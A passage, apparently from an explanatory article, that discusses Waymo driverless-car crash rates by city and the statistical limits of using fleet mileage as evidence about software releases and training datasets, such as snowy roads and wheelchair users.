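| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | not in the study | 87% lower |

The Austin result in the third column means little, because Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024. If a rate is based on three crashes, for example, the 95% interval for the expected number of crashes is 0.6 to 8.8. The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. The two columns cover different crashes over different periods, and Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

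Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) state in *Rise of the machines* that their results apply only to the driverless vehicles they examined. They could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not have to publish their mileage. They also say that their method, reading each report by hand, is unsustainable as fleets grow.

Nobody can yet draw a firm conclusion about deaths. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury category but doesn't report them separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed for 95% confidence, and the national rate is a poor benchmark for city streets.

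### A changing system and its data

The classical figure also assumes a single, unchanging system, and Waymo's total combines many software releases. The record is strong evidence that the company's way of developing, checking and releasing software has produced cars that crash less than people do in these cities, but it is weaker evidence about the newest release. Suppose a release drives 5 million miles before the next one replaces it. If it crashed at the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, it would be expected to have about one, and would have a 35% chance of having none. A sharp rise in minor injuries would show up much sooner. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using its safety framework and safety case rather than this record.

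The record gives even less information about any one dataset. A low crash rate depends on several kinds of sensor, cautious driving, remote staff who help in confusing situations, and the choice of where to operate. Together, these could make up for serious gaps in the detector's training data. None of Waymo's cities in the comparison gets appreciable snow, so 271 million miles provide no evidence about whether its images of snowy roads are sufficient. The total could also hide a much higher miss rate for people in wheelchairs.

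Fleet data can still support an argument about a dataset if developers break the data down by condition. For example, they could count the wheelchair users that the cars met, have people label a random sample of those encounters drawn from a source other than the detector, and compare the miss rate with the one in the safety case. If the fleet's miss rate is higher, they can check how many wheelchair users the training data contained, and in what settings.
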